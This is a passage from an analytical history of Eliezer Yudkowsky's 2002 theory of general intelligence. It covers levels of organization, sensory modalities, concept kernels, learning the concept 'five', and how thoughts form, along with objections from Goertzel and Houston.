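### A crude mind that is already complete

Evolution cannot plan, so it builds a complex mechanism only if each step brings some advantage at the time. Human ancestors accumulated elaborate systems for other purposes until, as Yudkowsky put it, evolution could "stumble across" general intelligence. This happened recently, so most of the brain's machinery evolved before general intelligence existed and has not had time to adapt to it.

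A human designer can plan ahead, and can change several parts at once even when each change alone would make things worse. Yudkowsky therefore expected a successful AI project to work in a different order from evolution, first building crude subsystems that fit together as "a complete but imbecilic mind" and then improving them. Any intelligence this mind had, however slight, would help with the rest of the work. He stressed that even this primitive first version would be complex and need a great deal of specific machinery.

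The advice to include every essential part from the start came from the rewrite, but the contrast with evolution gave him a new reason to think AI did not first have to match a clever animal's abilities.

This reasoning allows for the order but doesn't show that it works. The only known general intelligence appeared in a species that already had excellent senses and memory, and general thought may be useless until the parts it depends on are good. The comparison with the heart adds to this concern, because a body whose organs all barely work does not live long enough to improve them. Nobody had built a crude but complete mind, which could have settled the question.

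After the draft appeared, a reader named Emil Gilliam raised a different objection, that Yudkowsky had described the levels of human thinking and had not proposed any others for AI. Yudkowsky replied that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would probably be too difficult for human engineers, who would not understand it while building it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he dismissed this reply as an excuse. People who do not understand flight, he wrote, suppose that a flying machine needs feathers. He now thought that in 2002 he had been writing about the evolution of human intelligence while believing he was writing about AI.

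### The danger of tidying up

Yudkowsky did not want programmers to copy the brain exactly. He called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template", because it often finds good solutions but rarely the best. He expected that programmers would simplify the human design whether they meant to or not, and he wanted them to be nervous about doing so.

Yudkowsky's example was face recognition, for which people seem to have specialised brain machinery. He cited work from 1992 by the psychologist Susan Carey, who found that some disorders of face recognition come with other deficits. She suggested that the same machinery gives people very fine visual expertise in general, such as a birdwatcher might need to tell similar species apart. A designer might reasonably leave this machinery out of an early AI that will never meet anyone, treating it as a human peculiarity, but could then be omitting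 something that every visual system needs.

Yudkowsky knew that some biologists warned against assuming that every feature has a purpose. Their famous example was the spandrels of San Marco, the triangular spaces between the arches of the Venetian basilica, which artists decorated although no architect had put them there for decoration. He replied that the spandrels "are still holding the roof up". He thought early AI researchers had similarly overlooked a function when they left out the senses without asking what thinking uses them for.

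### Does a complicated brain rule out a simple principle?

The eye calculation shows that people must share whatever complicated machinery they have, but it does not show how much of that machinery general intelligence needs. A single learning rule present in every human brain would be just as universal as the eye.

The brain's complexity is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence requires a complex design. As Yudkowsky himself noted, evolution reuses what already exists and does not select for elegance, so it would probably produce a complicated brain even if a much simpler design could do the same job. He acknowledged that human thought may use the senses partly because they were available. A designer who can plan ahead is not bound by that history and might be able to avoid the complexity that came with it.

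Evolutionary psychology also had no settled account of general intelligence that he could use. Cosmides and Tooby distinguish "dedicated" intelligence, which solves one kind of problem well, from "improvisational" intelligence, which handles new ones. A desert ant uses the first kind to return home in a straight line after wandering in search of food. Cosmides and Tooby regard the second kind as a profound puzzle, and suggest that it "might" come from many specialised programs together with machinery that restricts temporary or local information to the situations where it applies. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, explains that it is puzzling because selection needs conditions that recur over generations, whereas improvisation exploits what is new in a situation. He proposes that general intelligence is adapted to abstract relations that recur in every environment, which would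 make its machinery widely applicable without making it simple. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* goes further and argues that selection also produced general learning mechanisms, which reach evolutionary goals by forming new associations.

Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* calls it highly unlikely that a single process underlies the general factor in intelligence, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. The factor describes differences between people, which Yudkowsky had told AI researchers to ignore, so the article may support him less than it seems to.

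Evolution is a simple process of variation and selection, and it produced human intelligence. Goertzel made a similar point in April 2002, in a discussion of the draft. He argued that evolution, and some neural networks and search methods, have a kind of general intelligence but use too many resources. Yudkowsky replied that they disagreed because they defined a pattern differently. For Goertzel, a pattern in something is a simpler representation of it. For Yudkowsky, it is a useful approximation that takes less computation. He gave the example of chess, where Deep Blue examined many millions of positions for each one that Kasparov considered, yet they played about equally well. Deep Blue's method is much simpler, but Kasparov's patterns make the game far easier to compute. Yudkowsky thought that neural networks and simulated evolution were like Deep Blue, because they can be applied to any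 problem but don't make it much easier.

Two other contributors to the book, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, worked from single principles. They offered mathematical theories of general intelligence, which Goertzel and Pennachin considered a meaningful description of the goal but not a practical way to reach it. Schmidhuber also had a working program, though it was far from general intelligence. It alternates between all possible programs one step at a time, favouring those that look most promising, and keeps its solutions for later use. It had solved the Towers of Hanoi, a standard puzzle about moving disks between pegs.

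The dispute with Goertzel is therefore about how much computing power simple methods need. Yudkowsky had good reason to think that they needed far too much for the computers of 2002, but evolution does not show that they would remain impractical as computers improved. His evidence from the history of AI has the same weakness, because he had argued in 1999 that the field formed its main ideas on machines weaker than a pocket calculator. Researchers who failed with a simple idea on such a machine learned little about what the idea could do on a much more powerful one.

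The supersystem claim also describes a finished mind, while a learning principle describes how to produce one. Both could be right if a simple method, given enough data and computing power, produces a network with many specialised and interdependent parts. Gingell's 2000 proposal to start with a learning system and raw data was close to this idea, which later results made look much better than it had in 2002. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* reports that research in the 2020s found that neural networks seem to arrive at the same universal representation whether they are trained for one task or as general-purpose predictors.

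## Code, sensory modalities and concepts in the 2002 theory

Yudkowsky had argued that a mind consists of many interdependent parts, but this does not tell a programmer which parts to build. He took up that question in the second and longest part of the 2002 paper. In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, he wrote that one of the paper's goals was to use levels of organization to structure the understanding of thought. He named the theory Deliberative General Intelligence, or DGI, because he put deliberation, the process people notice as inner speech when they work on a problem, at the centre of the mind.

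### Levels of organization

Yudkowsky used the human body as an example of levels. Atoms form molecules, molecules form proteins, and the higher levels are cells, tissues, organs, organ systems and the whole body. Each level consists of the one below it but also has a design of its own. Natural selection shaped the heart as well as the cells in it. He expected the same of a mind, so he did not think intelligence would simply appear once programmers got the lowest level right.

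| Level | What belongs to it | Where it comes from in an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs and data structures (in people, neurons) | Programmers write it |
| Sensory modalities | Systems such as vision | Programmers design them in advance |
| Concepts | Stored categories such as "red" | The AI learns them from experience |
| Thoughts | Structures of concepts, each put together for one occasion | The AI invents them |
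| Deliberation | Explaining, predicting, planning and designing | Sequences of thoughts |

These five levels are the layers of the 2000–2001 rewrite, and Yudkowsky did not derive their number from anything. The three middle levels differ in origin, since modalities are wired, concepts are learned and thoughts are invented. Code is below them because everything else is made of it, and deliberation is above them because one thought rarely solves a problem. Some things fit the levels badly. Beliefs are learned like concepts but structured like thoughts, and the hippocampus, which helps form memories, is on the modality level although it is not a sense. Yudkowsky regarded the levels as aids to understanding and accepted such exceptions.

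Yudkowsky was less concerned with the exact number of levels than with leaving any out. He thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to build a high-level process without the levels beneath it, and he illustrated this with an imaginary research team that does not know how computers add. A processor adds two 32-bit numbers by working on their ones and zeroes column by column, with a small rule for the eight possible combinations of two bits and a carried bit. The team sees only whole numbers, so it types in facts, such as that twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven. A complete list would need about 18 billion billion entries, because each number has about 4.3 billion possible values. The team discovers a "common-sense problem" for addition, recruits volunteers over the Internet to enter more sums, and argues about what gives the token "thirty-seven" its meaning.

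Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy was partly unfair. It shows that such a mistake would produce these symptoms, but AI's troubles could have had another cause. The story also works because every reader knows what the team has missed, whereas in 2002 nobody could point to the missing rules of thought.

### The code level

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to write much less of the mind directly than they were used to. Ordinary programming turns a person's method for solving a problem into instructions. A programmer who approaches AI this way tends to write code that solves the test problems instead of building a mind that can solve them. As in the rewrite, he therefore limited code to the machinery of the modalities and other built-in systems.

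The brain's lowest level works very differently from a computer's. These are the main contrasts that Yudkowsky drew:

| | Neurons | Computers of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a row per second | About 200 | About 2 billion |
| Work done at the same time | About 100 trillion connections | A few processors, or a cluster of machines |
| Effect of a small random error | Usually slight | Often a crash |
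| Easy tasks | Completing partial patterns, grouping similar things | Exact copying, long calculations, recording their own steps |

A brain has time for only 200 steps a second, so it has to do many simple things at once. For example, it might recall a similar event by comparing the present situation with all its memories simultaneously. Yudkowsky had no evidence that it does, but it could, because the neurons that store a memory can also do the comparing. A computer has to fetch each memory and then compare it.

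Yudkowsky saw two ways to deal with the huge task of comparing the present situation with every memory. Programmers could make the comparison as efficient as possible, or they could ask what memory would look like if it had evolved on a computer. His example of the second approach was "fuzzy hashing". A hash turns an item into a short code that determines where the computer stores it, and a fuzzy hash would give similar memories the same code. If an AI had a million memories spread evenly over a thousand places, it would have to compare the present situation with only the thousand memories in one place. It would miss any similar memory stored elsewhere, including some that a person would find obvious. Yudkowsky hoped longer chains of reasoning would make up for this.

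Ben Houston, a fourth-year student of cognitive science and neuroscience at Carleton University in Ottawa, sent objections to the SL4 list within hours of the draft's release. He wrote that 200 signals per second was probably only the median, since some neurons reach about 1,000. Yudkowsky had also calculated that a signal in the fastest nerve fibres could cross the brain in one step, so any neuron could in principle be one step from any other. Houston replied that signals usually pass through a chain of neurons and put the real figure at five steps or more, which allows at most 40 crossings per second at 200 steps per second.

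This suggests the brain has even less time to work with, which supports Yudkowsky's argument that it must rely on doing many things at once. Houston also raised a more awkward objection, that chemical processes inside each neuron might carry as much information as its signals. If so, counting connections underestimates the brain's power, and an AI might need far more hardware to match it.

The remaining difference is the brain's tolerance for errors, which Yudkowsky traced to evolution. Every inherited improvement began as an error or a new mixture of genes, so evolution could not have got far with designs that small changes usually ruined. Programs did not evolve this way, and although a programmer's thoughts can be slightly off and still lead to usable code, the code is fragile. Yudkowsky doubted that any new programming language would remove the difference, and expected that programmers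 would have to design error tolerance as a separate feature. He gave no method for doing so, only the name "fuzzy hashing" for a kind of algorithm that might help.

### How a modality works

Yudkowsky took human vision as his model of a sensory modality. The retina has about 100 million rods and 5 million cones, but the optic nerve has only about a million fibres, so the retina has to compress its signals. Its first layer replaces raw brightness with the difference between each spot and its surroundings. Further layers pick out edges, uniform areas and movement. The signals then pass through a relay, the lateral geniculate nucleus, to the primary visual cortex, which begins to extract orientation, colour, depth and motion. From there, one stream of processing goes to areas that recognise objects and another to areas that deal with space.

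Each stage of visual processing makes the next one easier. A corner detector can combine the results of two edge detectors, but it would have to be extremely complicated to work directly from 105 million rods and cones. The stages could also evolve one at a time, beginning with a single light-sensitive spot on the skin. Human designers can add several stages at once, but Yudkowsky still wanted each step to be small, because concepts would have to connect to the modality's features.

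Yudkowsky called the units that find features "feature detectors", and proposed that the same units also work in reverse as "feature controllers". When a person sees a square, the detectors use differences in brightness to find the edges, and the edges to find the shape. When the person imagines a square, the controllers start from the shape and fill in the edges and details. He suggested that controllers were useful before imagination evolved, because an animal with a rough idea of the whole scene can make better sense of its unclear parts.

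Several findings suggest that imagination uses the visual system. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues used brain scans to show that mental images activate the primary visual cortex. Finke and Schmidt used a colour illusion. People who look at green horizontal bars alternating with red vertical ones later see faint colours in black-and-white bars, reddish if the bars are horizontal and greenish if they are vertical. Finke and Schmidt found a similar but weaker effect after people formed mental images. Few volunteers would have known about the illusion, so they are unlikely to have faked the effect, as the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn suspected they had. Yudkowsky also cited an estimate that a cat has about a million fibres running from the relay to the visual cortex and about ten million running back.

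These findings support the claim that imagining something involves parts of the brain used for seeing, but they do not show that each detector is also a controller. Yudkowsky acknowledged that feature controllers were consistent with neuroscience but not part of it, while his theory required them. The fibres running back to the relay might have other uses, and Houston pointed to several papers with evidence that they help to control contrast. He also mentioned accepted evidence that two-way signals between the front of the brain and areas further back keep information in short-term memory. This is closer to what Yudkowsky needed, since the brain has to hold an image to think about it.

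### What a modality should detect

A programmer designing a new modality has to decide which features it should extract. Yudkowsky approached this through the psychologist Roger Shepard's explanation of why people have three kinds of cone. The light that reaches the eye depends on both the surface and the illumination, so a reddish object in bluish light can look to the eye like a bluish object in reddish light. To recognise the same berry at noon and at sunset, the brain has to correct for the change in the light.

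Researchers had measured 622 samples of natural light and found that they varied in three ways. Light can be brighter or darker, yellower or bluer depending on whether the sun shines directly on the object, and redder or greener depending on the sun's height and the moisture in the air. Three kinds of cone are just enough to correct for this, but too few to tell all natural surfaces apart, since surfaces vary in about five to seven ways. Shepard concluded that colour vision serves to make an object look the same on different occasions. The match between three kinds of variation and three kinds of cone cannot be the whole explanation, because most other mammals see by the same natural light with only two kinds of cone.

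Yudkowsky concluded that a modality should detect what stays the same when appearances change. A chess pawn looks like the same pawn when tilted, and he wanted the codic cortex to treat programs the same way. The Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, can be computed by a loop or by a function that calls itself. The modality should perceive these as one algorithm in two "orientations". He posed this as a question for designers and did not say which features would achieve it.

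Yudkowsky thought that a sensory modality for code that handled every possible program equally well would probably be extracting the wrong information. His analogy was human vision, which works only on the kinds of scene that occur in nature. He was also suspicious of filling the modality's own code with special cases, because this would make it harder for concepts to connect to the modality, and because choosing between many cases is a job for deliberation.

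### The argument that AI needs modalities

Most early AI programs had no senses, and Yudkowsky offered their failure as a reason to try something else. He saw that "we tried it and it didn't work" was too general an argument, because those programs also couldn't walk on two legs and nobody blamed their failure on that. He needed to explain what senses contribute to thinking.

Yudkowsky argued that a program with a sensory modality could work out facts that it would otherwise have to store. He took his example from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who listed things that people know about travelling along a route. Someone who has gone from A to B and from B to C has gone from A to C. If one traveller overtakes another on the way to B, the one in front is closer to B. There is no end to such facts, but a mind that can picture two dots moving along a line can see each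 fact in the picture when it needs it.

Modalities also supply the material from which a mind learns concepts. Yudkowsky cited the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compared a program that has only tokens to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry would lead only to other entries.

The route example supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky wanted. A program could store each traveller's position as a number, such as 3 or 7 on a road of length 10, and get both facts by comparing the numbers, without a picture. The program does need a representation whose parts behave like what they stand for, but not every such representation is a sense in the ordinary meaning of the word.

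Yudkowsky meant something broader, as he explained when Goertzel asked him in April 2002. He wrote that even "differential operator", a mathematical term for an operation involving rates of change, is perceptual, because people who understand it have abstract models they can perceive and skills for using them. He had recently begun to reserve "sensory" for information from sense organs, and used "perceptual" for much more, including imagined objects that belong to no sense. Goertzel found this acceptable only if Yudkowsky said so explicitly, and he was right to insist. If any internal model that a mind can examine counts as perceptual, it is hard to think of an intelligent program that would be a counterexample to the claim.

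### Senses for a young AI

Yudkowsky advised against starting with artificial eyes and ears. Human vision is extremely complicated, nobody understood it completely, and it suits a world that a young AI does not need to live in. A team that copied only what neuroscientists agreed on might leave out feature controllers. He proposed putting the AI in a simulated environment and designing modalities for that environment. He suggested three possibilities, from easiest to hardest: billiard balls that obey Newton's laws, a 100-by-100 Go board, and a simple kind of program code.

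In the billiards world, the AI's equivalent of rods and cones would receive the same data that the simulation uses, such as each ball's position. People have to work back from patterns of light to the objects that caused them. Programmers could give the AI the same problem by blurring its data and then writing a modality to reconstruct what they had hidden, but Yudkowsky expected the two steps to cancel out. He thought the important part of the modality was the features above the raw data, which in billiards might include which balls form a group and which are about to collide. *Sensory modality for code*, a later blog post about the paper, begins with a similar distinction in robot football, where a camera above the field sends a program signals that are not yet a sensory modality.

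He also recommended making a sensory modality equally sharp everywhere. Human vision is sharp only in the centre, and making the whole field that sharp would take 10,000 times as many cells in the visual cortex. The human arrangement saves cells, but the brain's internal map of an object changes shape as the object moves away from the centre. He thought that this would make simple design problems very hard for programmers, so a small, uniform modality would be better at first. He conceded that a simplification of this kind can become hard to remove, like the two-digit years that programmers had to hunt down before 2000.

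The simulated world would still need some unpredictability, real-time events, and objects made of parts. Yudkowsky recognised that the advice therefore depends heavily on a correct theory of what modalities do. It also replaces the one modality that scientists had studied in detail with others that nobody had designed. He did not list the features that a billiards modality would need.

### Four ways a model can fit the world

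Philosophers of AI had often defined knowledge as a mapping between data in a program and things in the world. Yudkowsky thought this definition was too easy to satisfy, because the mapping might exist only in the programmer's mind. He preferred to ask what an AI can do with its model, and distinguished four "bindings" between a model and the thing it represents, each a harder test than the one before.

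| Binding | What the AI must have or do | An AI and a billiard ball |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Something in its model corresponds to something in the world | The model puts the ball 20 centimetres from the cushion, and it is there |
| Predictive | Predict what will happen | The ball is rolling at 10 centimetres a second, the AI expects it to reach the cushion in two seconds, and it does |
| Decisive | Predict the results of several known actions and choose the best | The AI can push the ball left, push it right or leave it alone, and it chooses the action that keeps the ball off the cushion |
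| Manipulative | Picture a result it wants and invent the actions that produce it | The AI wants the ball to stop behind another one, and works out the angle and strength of the push |

The last two bindings differ in how many actions are possible. An AI with three possible actions can try each of them in its model. If it can instead push at any of 3,600 angles and with any of 100 strengths, a single push has 360,000 possibilities, and two pushes in a row have about 130 billion. Trying them all soon becomes impractical, so the AI has to work back from the result it wants to an action.

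Yudkowsky also thought that a match between complicated patterns is much better evidence of a real connection than a match between simple ones. A program guessing at random will get a single letter of the alphabet right once in 26 tries, but a string of seven random letters only once in about 8 billion. He therefore put little weight on single points in an image, which a stray ray of light can change, and much more on the perception of a whole object.

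A designer can test a finished AI for these bindings but cannot build them in as parts. The bindings also do not measure how general an AI is. Deep Blue had at least a decisive binding to the chessboard, because it could predict the position each legal move would produce and choose the best move, but it had none of the concepts that Yudkowsky thought a mind needs.

### What concepts consist of

The traditional view in AI and logic was that a concept is a list of conditions, and that people form one by ignoring information. To get "red", they ignore shape and size and keep the colour. Yudkowsky thought this worked only for concepts close to the surface of a modality. Vision already extracts colour, so forming the concept "red" takes little further processing.

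He called the heart of a concept its "kernel", a pattern produced from experience that acts on a modality's features. The kernel tests whether the concept applies to what the AI perceives by acting on the feature detectors, and changes what the AI imagines by acting on the feature controllers. The designer has to find a form for kernels that can do both, has enough internal structure for concepts to combine, and lets the AI learn new concepts with a reasonable amount of computing. He thought the difficulty of meeting all these requirements together was closer to the product of the separate difficulties than to their sum.

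His clearest mechanism is clustering on a single feature. In one game, an AI has to find the objects that open a lock, and the hidden rule is that red ones do. If colour is simplified to a redness score from 0 to 100, the objects that opened the lock might score 88, 90, 91 and 91, while the others range over the whole scale. The AI detects that the successes are unusually close together and stores a kernel containing the feature (colour), the average (90) and the spread (about 1). An object that scores 89 fits the concept well, but one that scores 70 does not. To imagine something red, the AI sends the value 90 to the controller for colour.

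The last step is harder than it looks because someone who imagines a red lemon still sees the dimples and the shading, so the kernel can't simply paint every point the same red. It has to change the colour of the lemon's surface and let the rest of the image adjust. Yudkowsky used this as an argument against teaching a neural network the concept. A network could easily learn to detect red things, but one that learned to *make* things red by triggering the detector might score best by producing a flat red patch in the shape of a lemon.

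In Yudkowsky's account, an AI forms a concept by having the right experiences, grouping them, noticing a possible similarity, checking it, creating the concept's kernel and then starting to use the new concept. Noticing takes the most computation of these stages, because the AI has to keep looking for similarities that nobody told it to expect. He suggested running simple checks all the time and more demanding ones only after a hint. Distant computers on a network could look for hints, since a false one would do no harm if the AI checked it. He thought that testing what the AI sees against every concept it has learned might take even more computation, possibly more than any other process in the system.

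Clustering cannot detect a relation between two features, or that red and green keys open the lock alternately. But an AI that already has the concepts "red" and "green" could notice the alternation, because the sequence would look like a simple repetition. Learning easy concepts thus makes harder ones easier to notice. Yudkowsky expected both people and good AIs to use a repertoire of methods, possibly including clustering, but he did not describe the others.

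The psychological evidence counts mainly against the traditional view that a concept is a list of conditions that a thing either meets or fails. Eleanor Rosch had shown that people regard some members of a category as more typical than others, which is hard to explain on that view. A kernel with a central value and a spread fits her results, but so would many other kinds of stored pattern. Her results therefore do not show that people have kernels, or that one kernel serves both recognition and imagination. Other experiments showed that people recognise a word faster after a related one. Yudkowsky took this as a hopeful sign that even the brain does not search all its concepts equally, which would make the problem easier for a computer.

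While editing the draft, Yudkowsky discovered that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou had published one of the theory's main ideas in 1999. In Barsalou's *Perceptual Symbol Systems*, too, concepts come from perceptual experience and combine to create mental images. Yudkowsky gave Barsalou full credit for publishing the idea first. The idea is more plausible because two people arrived at it separately, though both drew on much the same research.

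### Learning the concept "five"

The longest worked example in the paper is the concept "five". An AI has to discover what the strings hcfrb, yhumd, exbvb and gxqrc have in common that ndaxfw, qiqa, r, rvm and zinw lack. The analogy program Copycat had a built-in ability to count letters, but Yudkowsky asked how an AI without any sense of number could find the answer. Ignoring information does not help, because the number of letters is not among the features this AI perceives.

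Once it has the concept, the AI can use the method that he had described in 2001 for "three billiard balls", pairing a new group with a remembered example and checking that nothing is left over. The new part in 2002 was an account of how the AI could arrive at this method:

1. It learns that objects persist and do not appear or vanish by themselves. Its modality should make this the default, as human vision seems to do even in infants.
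2. It learns to pair things uniquely. Putting pegs into holes teaches this, because one peg can't fill two holes and two pegs won't fit into one.
3. It learns to notice when something is left over.
4. It combines unique pairing with the requirement that nothing is left over, and so gets one-to-one matching.
5. It notices that all the right answers in some task match the same remembered group. It stores that group as its example of "five".

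Yudkowsky wanted small steps so that the AI could learn from its mistakes. If it tried to form the whole concept at once and got a wrong answer, it could not tell whether it had paired one object twice, overlooked one or remembered the wrong example. If it had already practised unique pairing with pegs, it could trust that part and look for the mistake elsewhere.

The AI would practise on "microtasks" in its simulated world. To learn the concept "five", the AI might face a series of gates, each with four groups of billiard balls and a button beside each group. It chooses a group by touching its button with a ball it controls, and another ball moves to signal success or failure. The AI has learned the rule once it passes ten gates in a row on the first try. With four choices at each gate, it would do this by luck about once in a million attempts. To teach one-to-one matching, the programmers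 could give it nine pegs and three rooms with four, three and two holes. It has to divide the pegs among the rooms before it can put any into holes.

The AI might pass the gates with the wrong concept. If the AI takes about the same time to look at each ball, it could learn to choose groups that take about 20 milliseconds to understand. Psychologists had made a similar mistake with infants. Their experiments seemed to show that babies notice the number of things in a small group, but the babies turned out to be responding to the total length of the outlines. Yudkowsky warned that even an AI with all the preparatory concepts might need a more complicated task before "five" became the simplest right answer.

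Writing a counter would take a programmer minutes, so he had to explain why the AI should go to so much trouble. He gave two names to the faults of ready-made knowledge. "Opacity" means that the AI cannot take the knowledge apart and change it, and "isolation" means that it lacks the related concepts it would have picked up on the way. A counter for billiard balls could not count groups of balls, or the AI's own thoughts, unless the programmer had allowed for each case. Small changes to the matching method, by contrast, give a whole family of useful concepts:

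| Change to the method | Resulting concept |
|---|---|
| Allow leftovers in the new group | Five or more |
| Allow leftovers in the remembered example | Five or fewer |
| Require leftovers in the new group | More than five |
| Compare two new groups with each other | The same number |

Yudkowsky gave the first two of these the wrong way round, but this does not affect his point. A better objection comes from an experiment he mentioned in a note. Rats learned to press one lever after two tones or two flashes, and another after four tones or four flashes. When they got two tones and two flashes together, they pressed the lever for four. Their ability to judge quantity seems to be inborn, yet it worked across hearing and sight. Yudkowsky answered that evolution tends to produce more flexible machinery than a programmer who sets out to write a counter. That may be so, but then built-in abilities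 are a problem only when programmers are careless.

The account explains some steps much better than others. Once the AI can match groups one to one, finding "five" is much like finding "red", since all the right answers share one property. But clustering could not have produced the matching method itself, which requires the AI to join two things it knows into a new procedure. Yudkowsky did not say how it would do this, and he accurately described his paper as a "descriptive rather than a constructive account" of intelligence. The AI would also need a few hand-written concepts to begin with, because it could not attempt the gates without knowing what a button is.

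Yudkowsky's main reason for learned concepts was that an AI must solve problems its designers did not foresee. He conceded that "five" was a poor example of this, since no designer would forget about numbers. The tasks also depend on foresight, because somebody who already understands "five" has to choose the pegs, rooms and gates that lead to it. Nobody can prepare such a sequence for a concept that people don't have. Yudkowsky hoped that what the AI learned on easy problems would carry over to difficult ones, where it would have to find the steps by itself.

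## Thoughts and deliberation in the 2002 theory

An AI that has learned the concept "five" still has to use it. In April 2001 Yudkowsky had said only that concepts combine into thoughts and that a mind solves a problem through a series of thoughts. In his milestones that August, he added that the AI's own mental images would eventually set off its thoughts, but he did not explain how. The rest of Part II of the 2002 paper is about how a mind puts a thought together, why it has that thought rather than another, and what turns a series of thoughts into reasoning.

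Yudkowsky compared concepts to bricks and thoughts to houses. Just as a house might consist of a single brick, a thought might consist of a single concept. The concept "bird" becomes a thought when someone uses it to picture a bird.

### A triangular light bulb

Yudkowsky had already used the triangular light bulb against Broderick's Hopfield networks. In 2002 he asked readers to close their eyes and picture one immediately, without reasoning about it. He saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges. Others might see sharp edges, or a fluorescent tube bent into a triangle. He cared more about how the image came about, and reconstructed his own case roughly like this:

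1. His mind took the shape from the concept "triangular" and ignored other features of the triangles he remembered, such as their colour.
2. A triangle is flat and a light bulb is solid, so the two concepts conflicted. His mind replaced the triangle with a pyramid, perhaps by trying several related concepts at once and keeping the best fit.
3. The pyramid had sharp edges. The concept "light bulb" had brought along the knowledge that bulbs are made of glass, and he reacted to the imagined glass as he would to real broken glass.
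4. His mind rounded the edges, and the image stopped changing.

He estimated that all this took less than a second.

Yudkowsky called the process "holonic conflict resolution". The mind fills in the general features of an image first and the details later. When it meets a conflict, it either resolves the conflict at that level or passes it back to the level above, and it accepts a result that is good enough. Yudkowsky wanted a process that slow neurons could finish in time, unlike the settling of a Hopfield network.

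This goes further than Yudkowsky's earlier example of the green hotdog, which did not explain how the listener chooses what to colour green. He guessed that people learn "triangular" from things that share a shape but not a colour, so shape is the part of the concept they apply. A program that looks for the features its examples share could do something similar. Rounding the edges is harder, because the mind needs a way to vary the picture from sharp to smooth and may have to invent one on the spot. Yudkowsky thought this was the most interesting part, but did not explain it.

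He offered the exercise as an illustration, not evidence, because people catch only glimpses of such processes in themselves. In his later essay *Dreams of AI Design*, he warns that having a mind for decades does not teach anyone how to build one.

### Things nobody can picture

People also think about things they can't picture. Someone may know only that an object costs $1,000. Yudkowsky suggested that the mind might keep track of such an object without using any particular sense, and attach descriptions to it. If the person learns that the object is red, the concept "red" stays attached, with no mental image to colour, until they see the object. They can still reason with the concept in the meantime. If they believe that all penguins are green, they can conclude that the object is probably not a penguin.

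Reasoning without mental images looks a lot like the classical program that derives that a canary has wings from tokens and rules. Yudkowsky gave three answers to this. People know that red excludes green because they have seen both colours. Even if a single step needs no image, the whole line of reasoning may still need them. And people often use a sense such as vision to think about abstract subjects, for instance by picturing a choice in a computer program as a fork in a path. He thought an early AI might need a full image where a person could manage with a description.

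Yudkowsky's answers are consistent with the claim that concepts come from experience, but they weaken the claim that people reason with images. He also told Goertzel that a mind can keep track of objects that are not tied to any of the senses. If so, some of the reasoning in his theory is more like classical AI than his attacks on it suggest, though it uses better concepts.

### Language and inner speech

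Yudkowsky still held that a listener rebuilds a structure of concepts from a sequence of words, as with the green hotdog, but he now described the process in more detail. In "That is a telephone", "that" refers to something the listener already has in mind, and the rest of the sentence attaches a description to it. The listener processes grammar faster than meaning, and so may build a structure and then have to take it apart because it makes no sense.

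Yudkowsky used abstract images to explain why only humans have language. The linguist Derek Bickerton had proposed that language began as strings of words without grammar. Terrence Deacon, who wrote about the evolution of the brain, asked why no other species had developed even that, since many animals can connect what they see with what they hear. Yudkowsky guessed that an animal can learn that a signal goes with a thing or an action, but cannot use the signal to think of a category with no example in sight and then apply that category to an example that turns up later. He suspected that human ancestors first evolved this ability because it helped them think, and that thought and language could then each help the other improve.

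Yudkowsky thought people might talk to themselves just as a by-product of this shared history. Inner speech might also make thoughts easier to notice and remember, or help the mind turn them into images. He concluded that an AI could do without it if programmers found other ways to provide whatever inner speech contributes to human thought. The programmers would record the AI's concept structures and translate these for their own use, and the AI could learn to converse much later, as an ordinary skill.

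The advice is hard to follow, because a programmer cannot replace what inner speech does without knowing what that is. It also has a drawback that Yudkowsky did not discuss. An AI without language would have to discover in its simulated world many things that people could otherwise have told it.

### Where a thought comes from

Thoughts change mental images, and the changed images lead to new thoughts. Yudkowsky divided the making of a thought into suggestion and selection. Processes called "sequiturs" suggest thoughts, and processes called "verifiers" judge the suggestions. One sequitur, for example, constantly compares the current image with stored concepts and suggests "X is a Y" when it finds a match. Verifiers then judge the suggestion by how rare or useful the concept Y has been, whether X is already the centre of attention, and how the suggestion bears on everything else in the image.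 A suggestion becomes more interesting if it agrees or conflicts with other parts of the image, and one that connects with nothing will probably be dropped.

Suppose an AI in the billiards world is choosing between groups of balls, and a sequitur suggests that the group on the left is a five. If groups of five have opened the last three gates, the suggestion is important and becomes a thought. If the AI is busy steering its ball around an obstacle, it will probably never have the thought. Sometimes there is hardly any selection, as when a person touches a hot stove and thinks about the stove.

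Sequiturs resemble Eurisko's heuristics, but Yudkowsky put the two on different levels. Programmers build the sequitur that looks for matches of the form "X is a Y". The AI has to learn about particular Xs and Ys, including which concepts tend to be useful on which problems.

Most of the intelligence in this scheme may lie in the verifiers, and Yudkowsky admitted that a programmer would see no end to the factors that verifiers might take into account. He advised programmers to avoid panic by remembering that evolution collected a few methods that worked some of the time, rather than starting with every possibility and cutting them down. An early AI could miss many thoughts that are obvious to people, as long as the ones it had were enough for general reasoning. But evolution could try its methods on animals that lived or died by them, while a programmer needs some other way to tell whether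 a test for "interesting" is any good, and the paper does not give one.

Yudkowsky described the human mind as having one thought at a time, but he thought an advanced AI might follow several lines of thought at once. Houston disagreed about humans because he believed that the brain does many things at once on every level, with only a few bottlenecks, such as speech. He also asked why the section on thought did not discuss working memory, the system that holds information while a person uses it. He wrote that Yudkowsky had perfectly described its two parts, a loop for the sounds of words and a sketchpad for images. Yudkowsky could have compared his theory with the brain studies of working memory that Houston cited.

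### Beliefs and confidence

The mind stores beliefs and can reuse them, whereas a thought belongs to one moment. A belief has a condition and a conclusion and can be true or false, unlike a concept, which is useful or useless. An AI can form beliefs by generalising from experience or reasoning from other beliefs, and Yudkowsky thought the strongest beliefs have both kinds of support.

He wanted a belief to affect what the AI imagines and expects. His example is an AI that comes to believe all red billiard balls are gigantic.

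| Situation | What the AI does if it really has the belief |
|---|---|
| It imagines a red ball | It imagines a gigantic one |
| It sees that a ball is red before it has made out the size | It expects a gigantic ball |
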